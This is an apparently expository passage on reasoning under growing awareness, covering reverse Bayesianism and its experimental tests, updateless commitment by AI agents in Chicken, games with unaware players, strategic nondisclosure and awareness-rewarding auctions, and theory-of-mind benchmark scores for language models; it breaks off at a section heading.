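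The simplest update would be a single action that adds the rugby match to Alfred's vocabulary. But England won the rugby in both states, so he would now know the result. To avoid this, van Ditmarsch and colleagues use two actions that Alfred cannot tell apart. One adds the match to his vocabulary and enters it as a defeat. The other enters it as a win, and can take place only if England won the football. The result is three states:

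| State after the headline | Football | Rugby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | won | lost |
| 2 | won | won |
| 3 | lost | lost |

Alfred cannot rule out any of them, so he is aware of the rugby match without knowing who won it. He then finds that the football score was England 2, Netherlands 1. This is an ordinary announcement, which removes state 3 without changing his vocabulary. He now knows that England won the football but is still uncertain about the rugby.

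The example is meant to show how to raise awareness without giving away a result, but it doesn't quite succeed. The model has no state where England lost the football and won the rugby, so after the headline but before the score, Alfred would know that this had not happened, though he has no reason to rule it out. The second action also adds nothing to his vocabulary, so in state 2 he is still unaware of the rugby match. Dropping the second action's precondition and letting it add the match to his vocabulary too would fix both faults. A simpler fix is to include both rugby results from the start, as the four-state model of the owner and the buyer does for the lawsuit and the innovation, so that a single action that adds the concept is enough.

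### Keeping the old odds

An action model gives the new list of states but not their probabilities. Suppose the tenant gets headaches in her flat and has thought of two possible causes, mould and fresh paint. Only one can be right, and she gives mould a probability of 0.6 and paint 0.4. The neighbour then asks whether the cause could be carbon monoxide, a gas she has never heard of, and she gives this a probability of 0.2. How should she revise the other two probabilities?

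The best-known answer comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Possibilities that the agent was already aware of keep their relative odds. If $P$ gives the probabilities before awareness grows and $P^+$ those afterwards, then for any two of the old possibilities $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The tenant divides the remaining 0.8 between mould and paint, giving mould $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ and paint $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. Mould is still one and a half times as likely as paint. If she later rules out carbon monoxide, ordinary conditioning returns these probabilities to $0.48/0.8 = 0.6$ and $0.32/0.8 = 0.4$. The new step is therefore conditioning in reverse, which explains the name.

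When an old possibility splits, its parts share its probability. If the tenant realises that there are two kinds of mould, the probabilities she gives them should add up to the probability she gave mould before.

The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that many distributions preserve the old odds. The tenant could have given carbon monoxide a probability of 0.01 or 0.9 and still obeyed the rule.

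Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, including that an agent's ranking of lotteries with known odds does not depend on which acts it is considering. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later developed a more general version, in which a discovery can also rule out some of the old states.

### Do people keep the old odds?

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested the rule in two experiments. In the first, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn holding 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190 tokens. They then estimated the probability of each prize. Next, the experimenters brought out a second urn with 15 balls of a new value, either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied it into the first. This changed the true proportions from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32, 0.48 and 0.2, the same numbers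 as in the tenant example. The participants, who did not know how many balls there were, then gave new estimates.

The experimenters told some participants at the start that the urn contained "two and only two prizes" and warned the others that new kinds of ball might be added. Of the 193 who received the warning, 182 still gave the two known prizes probabilities that summed to exactly 100%, leaving none for anything new.

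The participants lowered their estimates for both old prizes, but the ratio between the two estimates hardly moved on average, changing by between −0.04 and 0.02 in each of the four groups. A Bayesian test favoured "no change" over "some change" by factors of about 7 to 16. A conventional test detected a shift in one group, but it was tiny. Only about a fifth of the participants kept their ratio exactly the same. The rest moved it up or down, most of them only slightly.

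In the second experiment, 174 participants at Warwick drew marbles from virtual urns with two to four colours. After each draw, they estimated the number of marbles of each colour they had seen and the number in colours they had not seen. After correction for the number of tests, none of the nine tests showed a significant change in the ratios when a new colour appeared. In two of them, the data were too weak to favour either a change or no change.

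These experiments test surprise more than missing concepts, because everyone can conceive of a green marble or a ball with another number on it. They also make the rule easy to follow. Adding new balls obviously does not change the ratio of the old ones, so a participant who never reconsidered that ratio would look like a perfect reverse Bayesian. *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes* (Becker, 2023), the registration of a follow-up, acknowledges this problem. In the follow-up, 241 participants made 40 draws from each of three urns. They knew that the contents might change after a certain number of draws, and half of them also knew that any new mixture would have five equally likely colours.

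*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people keep the old odds when the new world contains elements of the old one, but eventually give up their old model when the whole regime may have changed. This counts against the idea that people keep the old odds merely out of inertia, and it suggests that they consider doing so appropriate only in certain conditions.

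### When the old odds should change

Philosophers have looked for cases where a rational person should abandon the old odds. Steele and Stefánsson argue that when awareness grows, the agent's understanding of the old propositions changes too, so no clear line separates the beliefs that the discovery affects from those it doesn't. In a numerical version of their film example, a film-goer thinks a film is twice as likely to be in German as in French. She then realises that it may be a drama, gives this a probability of 0.4, and recalls that this cinema's dramas are always French. Her probability for German should then fall to $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.4$, and her probability for French should rise to 0.6.

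But the odds between a German thriller and a French thriller have not changed. The rule still holds for the four complete possibilities on her old list, and fails only for the broader propositions "German" and "French", which now also cover dramas. Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule to pairs of propositions for which the discovery is irrelevant. A discovery is irrelevant to a pair if the new possibility excludes both propositions, or if their odds are the same as before when we suppose that the new possibility is true.

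*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) gives two examples showing that even this is not enough. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, and then become aware that on some coins it shows Stonehenge.

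| | Before | A sensible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |

Before the discovery, "the singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" also had the same probability. If every pair of old propositions had to keep its odds, these two probabilities would have to stay equal, so the other tenant would get probability zero. The restricted rule avoids this by requiring only Bob and the landlord to keep their odds relative to each other, as they do in the table, because the new possibility excludes both.

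The restricted rule gives the wrong answer for the coin. Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so the rule keeps those two equally likely. Then either Stonehenge gets probability zero, or the probability that a fair coin lands heads drops below one half. The coin and tenant cases have the same logical structure and the same starting probabilities, so no rule that uses only these can give the right answer in both. Mahtani concludes that we have to consider the agent's dispositions towards propositions it is unaware of. You were already disposed to give tails a probability of one half whatever picture was on it, but you had no such disposition about tenants.

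Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that awareness growth has two stages. The agent first revises its list of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new list, and we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. This fits Mahtani's cases well, since in the coin case an old possibility, tails, splits in two, while in the singer case the list of suspects gets longer. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism by treating awareness growth as refinement. The coin is an easy case for this view, but the singer is harder because you would have needed to reserve some probability for people you had not thought of.

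Schipper raises a different doubt, asking why an agent should trust its old odds when it has just learned that its list of possibilities was incomplete. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that two possibilities are equally likely, gives 10% to the view that one is twice as likely as the other, and acts on whichever view is most probable. When it becomes aware of something new, the favoured view can be extended to the new list in ten ways, each with a probability of 9%, while the rival view has a single extension with 10%. The agent therefore switches to the rival, even though every step is consistent with reverse Bayesianism. The switch happens only because the agent acts on one view and ignores the others. If it averaged over all of them, its odds would be the same before and after.

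### Committing before one has thought of everything

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that advanced AI systems might commit to a plan before they have thought of every kind of opponent. They use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, so an AI might hurry to commit. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best before it sees any evidence, and sticks to it whatever it observes. It is hard to say what such an agent should do if it later becomes aware of a possibility it had not considered when it chose the policy.

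In one example, an AI called Alice plays against a predictor that predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. She sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor dares if Alice would respond by swerving, and otherwise swerves. So Alice commits to daring whatever the predictor does, and expects to get 0.

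Then the predictor dares, and it now occurs to Alice that there may be "crazy" predictors, who dare regardless of her policy. Such predictors need not be irrational. A more realistic one would be an opponent committed to a principle of fairness that she had never conceived of.

A closed-minded Alice ignores the discovery and dares. An open-minded Alice works out what probability $p$ she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start if she had thought of it, and follows the policy that would have been best given $p$. A policy of always daring gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, an average of $-10p$. A policy of swerving when the predictor dares gets −1, because both kinds of predictor dare against it. She should therefore swerve if $p$ is greater than 1/10.

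| Policy if the predictor dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if $p = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare (closed-minded) | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve (open-minded) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The open-minded Alice revises her starting probabilities but does not condition on what she has seen. If she decides that $p$ should have been 0.05, she dares, because the expected payoff of $-10 \times 0.05 = -0.5$ is better than the −1 she would get by swerving. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved. This one did not, so it must be crazy, and they crash. Alice accepts the crash because the policy was worth the risk under her revised starting probabilities.

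Open-mindedness also lets others exploit her. Suppose a normal predictor foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors. He then dares, which makes her think of them, and she swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent returns to its original plan whenever revising it would make it exploitable. Here the original plan is to dare, which is worth −5 on average if $p = 1/2$. They prefer to accept some exploitation.

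The most serious objection is that a prior reconstructed afterwards is arbitrary. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help, because Alice had only one hypothesis about the predictor and so has no old odds to preserve. Macé and colleagues give the unrealistic example of treating the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, so that $p = 1/2$. But if she distinguished 19 kinds of normal predictor from the crazy kind and treated all 20 as equally likely, $p$ would be 1/20 and she would dare. She also has to judge what she should have believed before the game, even though she thought of crazy predictors only because she saw one dare, or seem to. Macé and colleagues suggest she could consider how such opponents might have evolved, but their theory takes the priors as an input.

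The objection shows that open-mindedness alone does not determine what Alice should do, but it is weaker as an argument for closed-mindedness. A closed-minded Alice acts exactly as she would if she had decided that $p$ was below 1/10, so her choice also depends on a number, and she has never considered whether that number is reasonable.

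## Games in which the players are aware of different things

When the predictor dares in order to make Alice think of crazy predictors, he chooses his move for its effect on her awareness. Other players do better by keeping an opponent unaware of something. Ordinary game theory can't model either tactic because it assumes that all the players know every possible move.

### A leaking roof

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with a small game that we can tell as a story. Ann's roof leaks, and she can mend it herself or hire Bob. If she hires him, he can patch the roof or seal it with a new coating.

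| Ann | Bob | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| mends the roof | has no move | 1 | 1 |
| hires Bob | patches | 0 | 2 |
| hires Bob | seals | 2 | 3 |

If Ann knows all this, she sees that Bob would rather seal the roof than patch it, so she hires him and gets 2. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, since each is the best reply to the other. But if she has never heard of the coating, she thinks Bob can only patch. Hiring him would then give her 0, so she mends the roof herself and both get 1. The equilibrium of the full game tree is the wrong prediction here because in it Ann responds to a plan of Bob's that she cannot conceive of.

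Deleting the coating from the tree would predict Ann's choice correctly but describe Bob incorrectly, because he knows about the coating and knows that she doesn't. Suppose he can speak to her before she decides. If he stays silent, both get 1. If he mentions the coating, she works out that he would use it and hires him, which gives her 2 and him 3. So he mentions it, and he does not have to promise to use it, because his payoffs make that clear. If sealing were worth less to him than patching, mentioning the coating would achieve nothing.

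*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) gives an example in which an agent has no reason to tell a principal about an action she hasn't thought of. The principal can do some work herself or delegate it to the agent. She has thought of two actions the agent might take, and either would leave her better off than doing the work herself. But the agent prefers a third action, unknown to her, that gives him 10 and her 0. She delegates and gets 0, though she would have done the work herself if she had known about the third action. If we assume the agent gets 1 when she does the work herself, telling her would reduce his payoff from 10 to 1.

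### A family of trees

To represent Ann and Bob together, we need two trees, the full tree $\bar{T}$ and a poorer tree $T$ without the branch where Bob seals the roof. In general, we get the poorer trees by cutting branches from the full one. The remaining branches end in the same outcomes, with the same payoffs, as in the full tree.

At each decision point, the player who moves has an information set, which contains the points where the player thinks the game may be. In an ordinary game, this set always lies in the same tree as the decision point, but here it may lie in a poorer tree. At the start of $\bar{T}$, Ann's information set is the start of $T$. After she hires Bob in $\bar{T}$, his information set lies in $\bar{T}$, so he is aware of both his moves. But Ann imagines Bob as he is at the corresponding point in $T$, where his information set lies in $T$. We can find what each player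 thinks the other thinks by following one information set to the next, as in an unawareness structure.

*Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) lists the conditions such a family of game trees must meet. Some, such as confinement to a single tree, carry over from possibility sets. Others apply only to games. A player cannot imagine having an action she does not have. She also expects to go on seeing the game as she does now, even if the next move will change her view completely.

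This framework comes from Heifetz, Meier and Schipper. Halpern and Rêgo keep information and awareness apart. Their model has a set of games, one for an all-knowing modeller and one for each view of the game that some player might hold. A function $\mathcal{F}$ takes each decision point $h$ in a game $\Gamma^+$ to a pair:

$$\mathcal{F}(\Gamma^+, h) = (\Gamma^h, I)$$

Here $\Gamma^h$ is the game that the player moving at $h$ believes to be the real one, and $I$ is the set of points in $\Gamma^h$ where the player may be. Schipper likens this function to the awareness sets of Fagin and Halpern. Yossi Feinberg's framework instead describes each view by a list of names, in which "Ann, Bob, Ann" stands for how Ann thinks Bob thinks Ann sees the game.

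Halpern and Rêgo can also represent players who suspect that there is a move they are unaware of. Such a player's game tree contains a "virtual" move by the opponent, followed by the player's estimate of what it would lead to, which may be only a guess at the payoffs. Halpern and Rêgo compare this with chess programs, which search the tree to a certain depth and then evaluate the positions they reach. A government that believes its enemy has some unknown weapon could reason this way and might offer peace.

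### Generalised Nash equilibrium

A strategy in an ordinary game is a plan for every situation that could arise. An Ann who has never heard of the coating cannot plan for hearing about it, and by the time she hears, she cannot change what she has already done. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player $i$ a separate strategy $\sigma_{i,\Gamma'}$ for each game $\Gamma'$ that $i$ might take to be real. The collection $\vec{\sigma}$ of all these strategies is a generalised Nash equilibrium if, for every such player and game and every alternative strategy $\sigma$:

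$$EU_{i,\Gamma'}(\vec{\sigma}) \ge EU_{i,\Gamma'}(\vec{\sigma}_{-(i,\Gamma')}, \sigma)$$

The left side is $i$'s expected payoff in $\Gamma'$. The right side is $i$'s expected payoff there if $i$ switched to $\sigma$ and every other strategy stayed the same. Those other strategies include the ones $i$ would use under a different view of the game, so the definition in effect treats the Ann who knows about the coating and the Ann who doesn't as two players.

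Halpern and Rêgo use the same idea to prove that a generalised equilibrium always exists. They build an ordinary game in which each pair of a player and a view is a separate player, and chance decides at the start which of the games they play. The Nash equilibria of this large game correspond one to one with the generalised equilibria of the original.

Doubts about awareness can change the outcome of a game even when every player is aware of everything. Suppose Ann and Bob both know about the coating, but Ann thinks there is a probability $p$ that Bob has never heard of it. If she hires him, her expected payoff is $0 \times p + 2(1-p)$, which is more than the 1 she gets from mending the roof only if $p < 1/2$. If $p$ is higher, she mends the roof and both get 1, even though Bob was ready to seal it.

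Another equilibrium exists for any $p$. Bob plans to patch the roof even if he knows about the coating, so Ann mends it herself. The plan doesn't lower Bob's payoff, because Ann never hires him. But it is hardly believable, because once hired he would get 3 by sealing the roof and only 2 by patching it. Game theorists usually exclude such plans with sequential equilibrium, which requires sensible choices even at points that play never reaches. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) extends sequential equilibrium to games with unawareness.

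In other games, doubts about awareness help the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each does better individually by defecting. If they play a known number of rounds, the usual argument is that they will defect in every round. They will defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so they gain nothing by cooperating in the round before, and so on back to the first. Feinberg found in 2004 that a slight doubt about whether the opponent has thought of defecting can be enough for cooperation. Earlier explanations of this kind relied on a small chance that the opponent was irrational in just the right way. It seems more natural to assume that the opponent may not have thought of defecting, at least if the game is unfamiliar.

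### Reasoning about a game one has just discovered

In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds optimally to what the others actually do, so we need a reason to think the players can predict each other. The usual reason is that they have played the game many times and seen how others play it. Schipper objects that a player can't have learned how others use a move she had never conceived of. When players discover such a move halfway through a game, they have no past play from which to learn which equilibrium they are now in. The objection doesn't apply if nobody's awareness changes during play, or if players learn how people use a move when they become aware of it, but these are special cases.

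Rationalisability does without experience. We start with all the strategies and remove any that is not a best response to some belief about the others. We then remove any that is not a best response to some belief about the strategies that are left, and continue until nothing more drops out. When Bob can mention the coating, this takes three steps:

1. A Bob who knows about the coating and has been hired seals the roof, because 3 is more than 2. An Ann who has not heard of it mends the roof.
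2. An Ann who has heard of it expects Bob to seal the roof, so she hires him.
3. Bob expects this, so he mentions it.

*Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) extends David Pearce's strong form of rationalisability to games with unawareness, and proves that some strategies always satisfy it. In Pearce's version, a player who sees an unexpected move tries to explain it as a rational choice before treating it as a mistake. Schipper considers this reasoning, called forward induction, particularly important in games with unawareness, because a player who becomes aware of something is by definition surprised. If an opponent's action made her aware of it, she should ask what the opponent hoped to gain.

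Andrés Perea's 2022 version covers games in which all players move at once. Under common belief in rationality, each player chooses optimally given her own view of the game, believes that the others choose optimally given the views she thinks they hold, believes that they believe the same of others, and so on. A player can therefore reason faultlessly and still predict the wrong choice because she is wrong about another player's view. Common belief in rationality is less demanding than equilibrium, since players don't have to be right about what anyone does, but it also rules out fewer choices.

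### Where repeated play leads

After the principal in Schipper's example has delegated once, she has seen the action she had never conceived of. The next time the two meet, they play a different game, in which her initial information set lies in the full tree, and she does the work herself. Both players chose rationally the first time, but their choices could not have been the settled outcome of repeated play, because making them changed the view of the game on which the principal had based her choice.

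Schipper models this as a discovery process that moves from one game with unawareness to another. The players' choices in each game determine the next. The moves and payoffs stay the same, but each player is now also aware of whatever they noticed during play. A game is self-confirming if rational play in it leads to no further discoveries. Schipper proves that every finite game has a discovery process in which players make rationalisable choices at each stage and eventually reach a self-confirming game. Players never lose awareness, so each round either adds to someone's awareness or leaves the game unchanged. Since the number of moves to discover is finite, the discoveries must eventually end.

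The final game has a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is optimal given her beliefs, nothing she observes contradicts those beliefs, and no player discovers that her view of the game is incomplete. A player may still be wrong about what would have happened if she had acted differently.

The process need not end in full awareness. If Bob has no chance to mention the coating, Ann mends the roof, sees nothing new and mends it again the next time. The game is self-confirming from the start, and both get 1 when they could have had 2 and 3. Ann never finds out about the helpful action because she does not hire Bob, whereas the principal finds out about the harmful one because she gives the agent the chance to use it. Repeated play therefore does little to make players aware of opportunities that their own caution keeps them from discovering.

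Schipper assumes that players care only about the current round. A patient agent might use a secret action less readily, since using it once reveals it.

The existence proof uses an extension of Kuhn's theorem, which relates two ways of choosing at random. A player can pick a complete plan at random before the game starts (a mixed strategy) or randomise separately at each decision (a behaviour strategy). Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy exactly when the game has perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they knew and did. Game theorists routinely rely on this result because behaviour strategies are much easier to work with.

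A player who is unaware of some moves cannot randomize over complete plans, so Foo and Schipper let her randomize over the partial plans she can conceive of. Perfect recall now also requires that she never lose awareness. This does not ensure that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, because a player who cannot conceive of the move that brought her to a decision might make up a different past and reason from that. With a further condition that excludes such delusions, every mixed strategy does have an equivalent behaviour strategy. The converse holds only if a player's awareness never changes along any path within a tree, which excludes every game in which someone discovers something during play. Most applications need only the direction from mixed to behaviour strategies.

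### When silence arouses no suspicion

The owner doesn't ask the buyer, "Will there be a lawsuit?" because, as far as the owner is aware, the question would lower the buyer's valuation from $100 a share to about $90 and end the sale. The buyer doesn't mention the innovation because, as far as the buyer is aware, that would raise the owner's valuation and also end the sale. Neither finds the other's silence suspicious, because neither can think of anything the other might be leaving out.

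Hiding information by staying silent is much harder when everyone is aware of the same things. Suppose restaurants have from one to five stars, all equally common, and can prove their rating by displaying a certificate in the window. If diners took an empty window to mean three stars, the average, restaurants with four or five would display their certificates. An empty window would then mean two stars on average, so restaurants with three would display theirs, and then those with two. In the end, diners correctly conclude that a restaurant with an empty window has one star. Economists call this unravelling. Paul Milgrom published the argument in 1981.

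Halpern and Piermont, in *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), consider a diner who has never heard of ratings. They assume that an empty window does not change his beliefs, which seems right, because he cannot wonder which certificates are missing. Any restaurant that is worse than he expects can then safely leave its window empty, so the argument fails at its first step.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*, reach the same conclusion with a cautious form of rationalisability. At each point in the game, a player must give positive probability to every strategy of the others that has not yet been eliminated and could have led to that point. All the information is revealed when everyone is fully aware, but some may remain hidden when the receiver is unaware of one dimension of quality.

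Li and Schipper point out in *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) that when a seller brings up a new dimension, a bidder cannot ignore it. Once aware of the dimension, she has to form some belief about it, and from then on she may take the seller's silence about its value as a bad sign.

Markets usually contain both aware and unaware customers. Li, Peitz and Zhao find that a monopolist is less likely to disclose information when more of its customers are unaware, because disclosure would also alert them. Better ad targeting leads to more disclosure, since the firm can inform the aware customers without alerting the unaware ones. A regulator who counted disclosures could therefore think that things were improving even though the unaware customers knew as little as before.

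### A test in the laboratory

An experiment on how unawareness affects disclosure needs a comparison group in which everyone is aware of what could be disclosed, because people often fail to disclose everything even then. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) note in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* that many experiments have found this. A common explanation is that senders do not think enough steps ahead.

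Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, had participants in the United States and China play sellers and buyers. The screens in their *Online Appendix for "Disclosure under Unawareness"* (2025) show how they created unawareness. For 15 rounds, the good had a quality of 2 or 3, which only the seller knew. The seller could send the message "2 or 3" or name the true number, but could not lie. The buyer then chose how many units to buy. In round 16, the good also had a feature, $a$ or $b$, and the buyer's payoffs were as follows:

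| Units bought | 2 with $a$ | 2 with $b$ | 3 with $b$ | 3 with $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 40 |

A buyer who knows the good's quality and feature should buy one, two, three or four units for the four combinations, from left to right. A buyer who knows neither, and thinks all four combinations equally likely, does best buying two, for an average payoff of 23.5. So a seller whose good has quality 2 and feature $a$ would prefer that the buyer not know this.

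In the control treatment, both players learned about the feature and saw the table before the seller sent a message. A buyer who then read a vague message had good reason to suspect the worst. In the unawareness treatment, only the seller learned about the feature at first. The seller could then send an old message, such as "2", or mention the feature. The buyer saw the table only if the seller mentioned the feature.

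Li and Schipper found unravelling in the control treatment but not in the unawareness treatment, as the theory predicts. In the theory, information stays hidden because buyers see nothing odd in a seller's silence. In the experiment, however, sellers naively raised the buyers' awareness of the feature and the buyers became confused, so the result is weak evidence for that explanation. The design may have added to the confusion, because buyers in the control treatment could study the table before the message arrived, while those in the unawareness treatment got the feature, the table and the message on one screen.

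### Paying people to speak up

If people keep quiet about what others have not thought of, whoever sets the rules can try to give them an incentive to speak. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) shows how, with procurement as its main application. Suppose a city wants a new building near a railway station. In an ordinary reverse second-price auction, each builder bids a price, and the lowest bidder gets the job and receives the second-lowest bid. Builders cannot raise the price they receive by bidding above their true cost, so they bid honestly. But honest bids leave out costs that the bidders have not thought of.

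Pram and Schipper mention an unexploded wartime bomb as something that digging near a station might turn up. In this made-up case, only the third builder has thought of it, and its first bid allows for the expected cost:

| Builder | First bid | Bid after hearing about bombs |
|---|---|---|
| First | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Second | $110,000 | $125,000 |
| Third | $135,000 | $135,000 |

An ordinary auction gives the job to the first builder for $110,000, although it is the most expensive of the three once we allow for bombs. The third builder has no reason to mention the bombs, since it loses either way. In Pram and Schipper's auction, the builders submit a description of their costs along with a price, and a mediator tells all of them about every factor that any of them has mentioned. They can then add detail to their earlier reports, and the process repeats until nobody wants to add anything.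 Here, the second builder wins and receives $135,000. The city also pays the third builder a reward, because that builder alone raised everyone's awareness to the final level.

The statement "we may or may not find a bomb" is a tautology, so it contains no information, but it has changed who should get the job. Pram and Schipper can reward such statements because people can hide a concept they have but cannot report one they lack. If the reward for awareness is large enough, each participant does best, as far as they can foresee at the time, by reporting everything truthfully, whatever the others do. The buyer does not have to be aware of everything either. It cannot promise a particular decision for circumstances it has not thought of, but it can promise to choose whatever turns out to be efficient, and a court could check this afterwards.

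For collective decisions in general, Pram and Schipper prove that a version of the mechanism never runs a deficit. They conclude that unforeseen circumstances do not necessarily excuse cost overruns. However, the participants pay for the rewards in this version, so someone may join and then regret it when another participant raises a point they had missed. People who suspect that they are unaware of something may therefore stay away. The procurement auction avoids this problem because the buyer pays for the rewards. Both versions assume that a project's value or cost to one participant does not depend on the others' private information, except through what those others bring to mind.

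### A buyer unaware of some sellers' costs

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who deals with one seller and has not thought of all the costs the seller might have. The seller can first make her aware of more of these possible costs. She then offers a menu of contracts, each of which sets a quantity and a payment, and designs it so that sellers with different costs will choose different contracts.

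If the buyer has thought only of low costs, a high-cost seller always tells her that higher costs are possible, because otherwise no contract on the menu would be worth taking. When there are three possible costs and she is unaware only of the highest, sellers with the two lower costs also want her to know about it. They look better by comparison, and she has to pay them more so that they do not choose the contract meant for the most expensive seller. With more than three possible costs, a lower-cost seller may not want her to know, because she may then concentrate on high-cost sellers and leave that seller without a contract designed for it.

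The buyer also has to consider who would have told her. She first rules out any cost that would have given a seller no reason to speak, then keeps the old odds between the remaining costs she already had in mind.

If the costs the buyer has not thought of are lower than those she has, no seller tells her about them. A high-cost seller would look worse by comparison. A low-cost seller can take a contract written for a high-cost one and keep the difference. If it costs him $6 a unit and the contract allows for $8, he makes an extra $2 on each. The buyer goes on paying for a costlier method than the seller uses, and his silence gives her no reason to ask whether a cheaper one exists.

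## How well language-model agents track what others know

Game theorists assume that the buyer with the menu of contracts works out, without error, which sellers would have spoken up. With language models, we have to measure this skill. The usual test is a short story followed by a question about a nested belief, meaning one character's belief about what another believes. Psychologists first put such questions to children, and they call the ability theory of mind.

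### Questions that need less nesting than they seem to

Suppose Amy, Ben and Carol watch a cake go into the fridge. Carol leaves, and Amy and Ben move the cake to the cupboard. Then Ben leaves too, and Amy moves it to the oven. Carol sees this through the window, but nobody knows she is there.

| Question | Answer | Event that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Amy think the cake is? | oven | Amy's move |
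| Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is? | cupboard | the move by Amy and Ben |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is? | fridge | the cake going into the fridge |

The order of a question is the number of characters in its chain of beliefs, so the last question is third-order. If all three had stayed in the kitchen and watched every move, the answer to the same question would be the oven, and a reader could get it right just by remembering where the cake ended up.

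You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, propose a measure that separates these two cases. Take a chain of $k$ characters, and let $s_j$ be the latest event that settles the belief for the first $j$ of them. The effective order of the question is the number of different events involved:

$$r = |\{s_1, \dots, s_k\}| \le k$$

In the story above, $r = 3$ for the last question. If everyone had watched every move, it would be 1.

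By this measure, older benchmarks are much easier than their labels suggest. You et al. checked the highest-order questions in three of them and found full effective order ($r = k$) in 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi, 6.6% of those in ExploreToM and 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM. In 85% of the fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter question. Usually an extra character had seen the same event as the previous character, or had missed only events that didn't affect the answer.

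Winnie Street and colleagues had used another benchmark, MoToMQA, to argue that language models match adults on higher-order questions. In an analysis by You and colleagues, no MoToMQA statement above the third level had full effective order. The models may still be able to reason at higher orders, but their scores on these questions are weak evidence that they can.

### Scores by depth and model

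To build HOPTOM, their own benchmark, You and colleagues decided who would see what before they wrote any stories. They designed ten plots involving lies, misunderstandings, secret observers and people who arrive late. Each plot has ten versions with different names and objects, and each version exists as a narrative and as a dialogue. Each of the 200 texts comes with five questions of full effective order, from first to fifth. Four control questions allow some kind of shortcut. The models have to write out their answers rather than pick from a list.

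The table gives the percentage of full-order questions answered correctly. The model scores are from September 2026, without extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering).

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
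| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| 20 people | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The people answered questions about only three of the stories and could not reread them, so their scores are little evidence of whether models are better than humans. Two of the models scored slightly higher at fifth order than at fourth, but this may be an artefact. In these stories, as in the one about the cake, the deepest belief is based on an early event, so a model that just names an early location will sometimes be right.

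With extended thinking, the four models averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order ones. An agent that reasons before it acts should therefore do much better than the table shows, but still get about two in five of these questions wrong.

The other result is that Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0% to 92.4% on the narratives, controls included, when You and colleagues offered seven answer options. They suggest that options give cues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. But the wrong options could include the real location and the answers to shorter questions, and GPT-6 Sol gained only three points. It seems more likely that Claude Opus 5.5 had worked out much that it didn't show in the open format. If so, its row in the table reflects how it answers questions as much as how well it tracks beliefs.

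### Stopping too early in the chain

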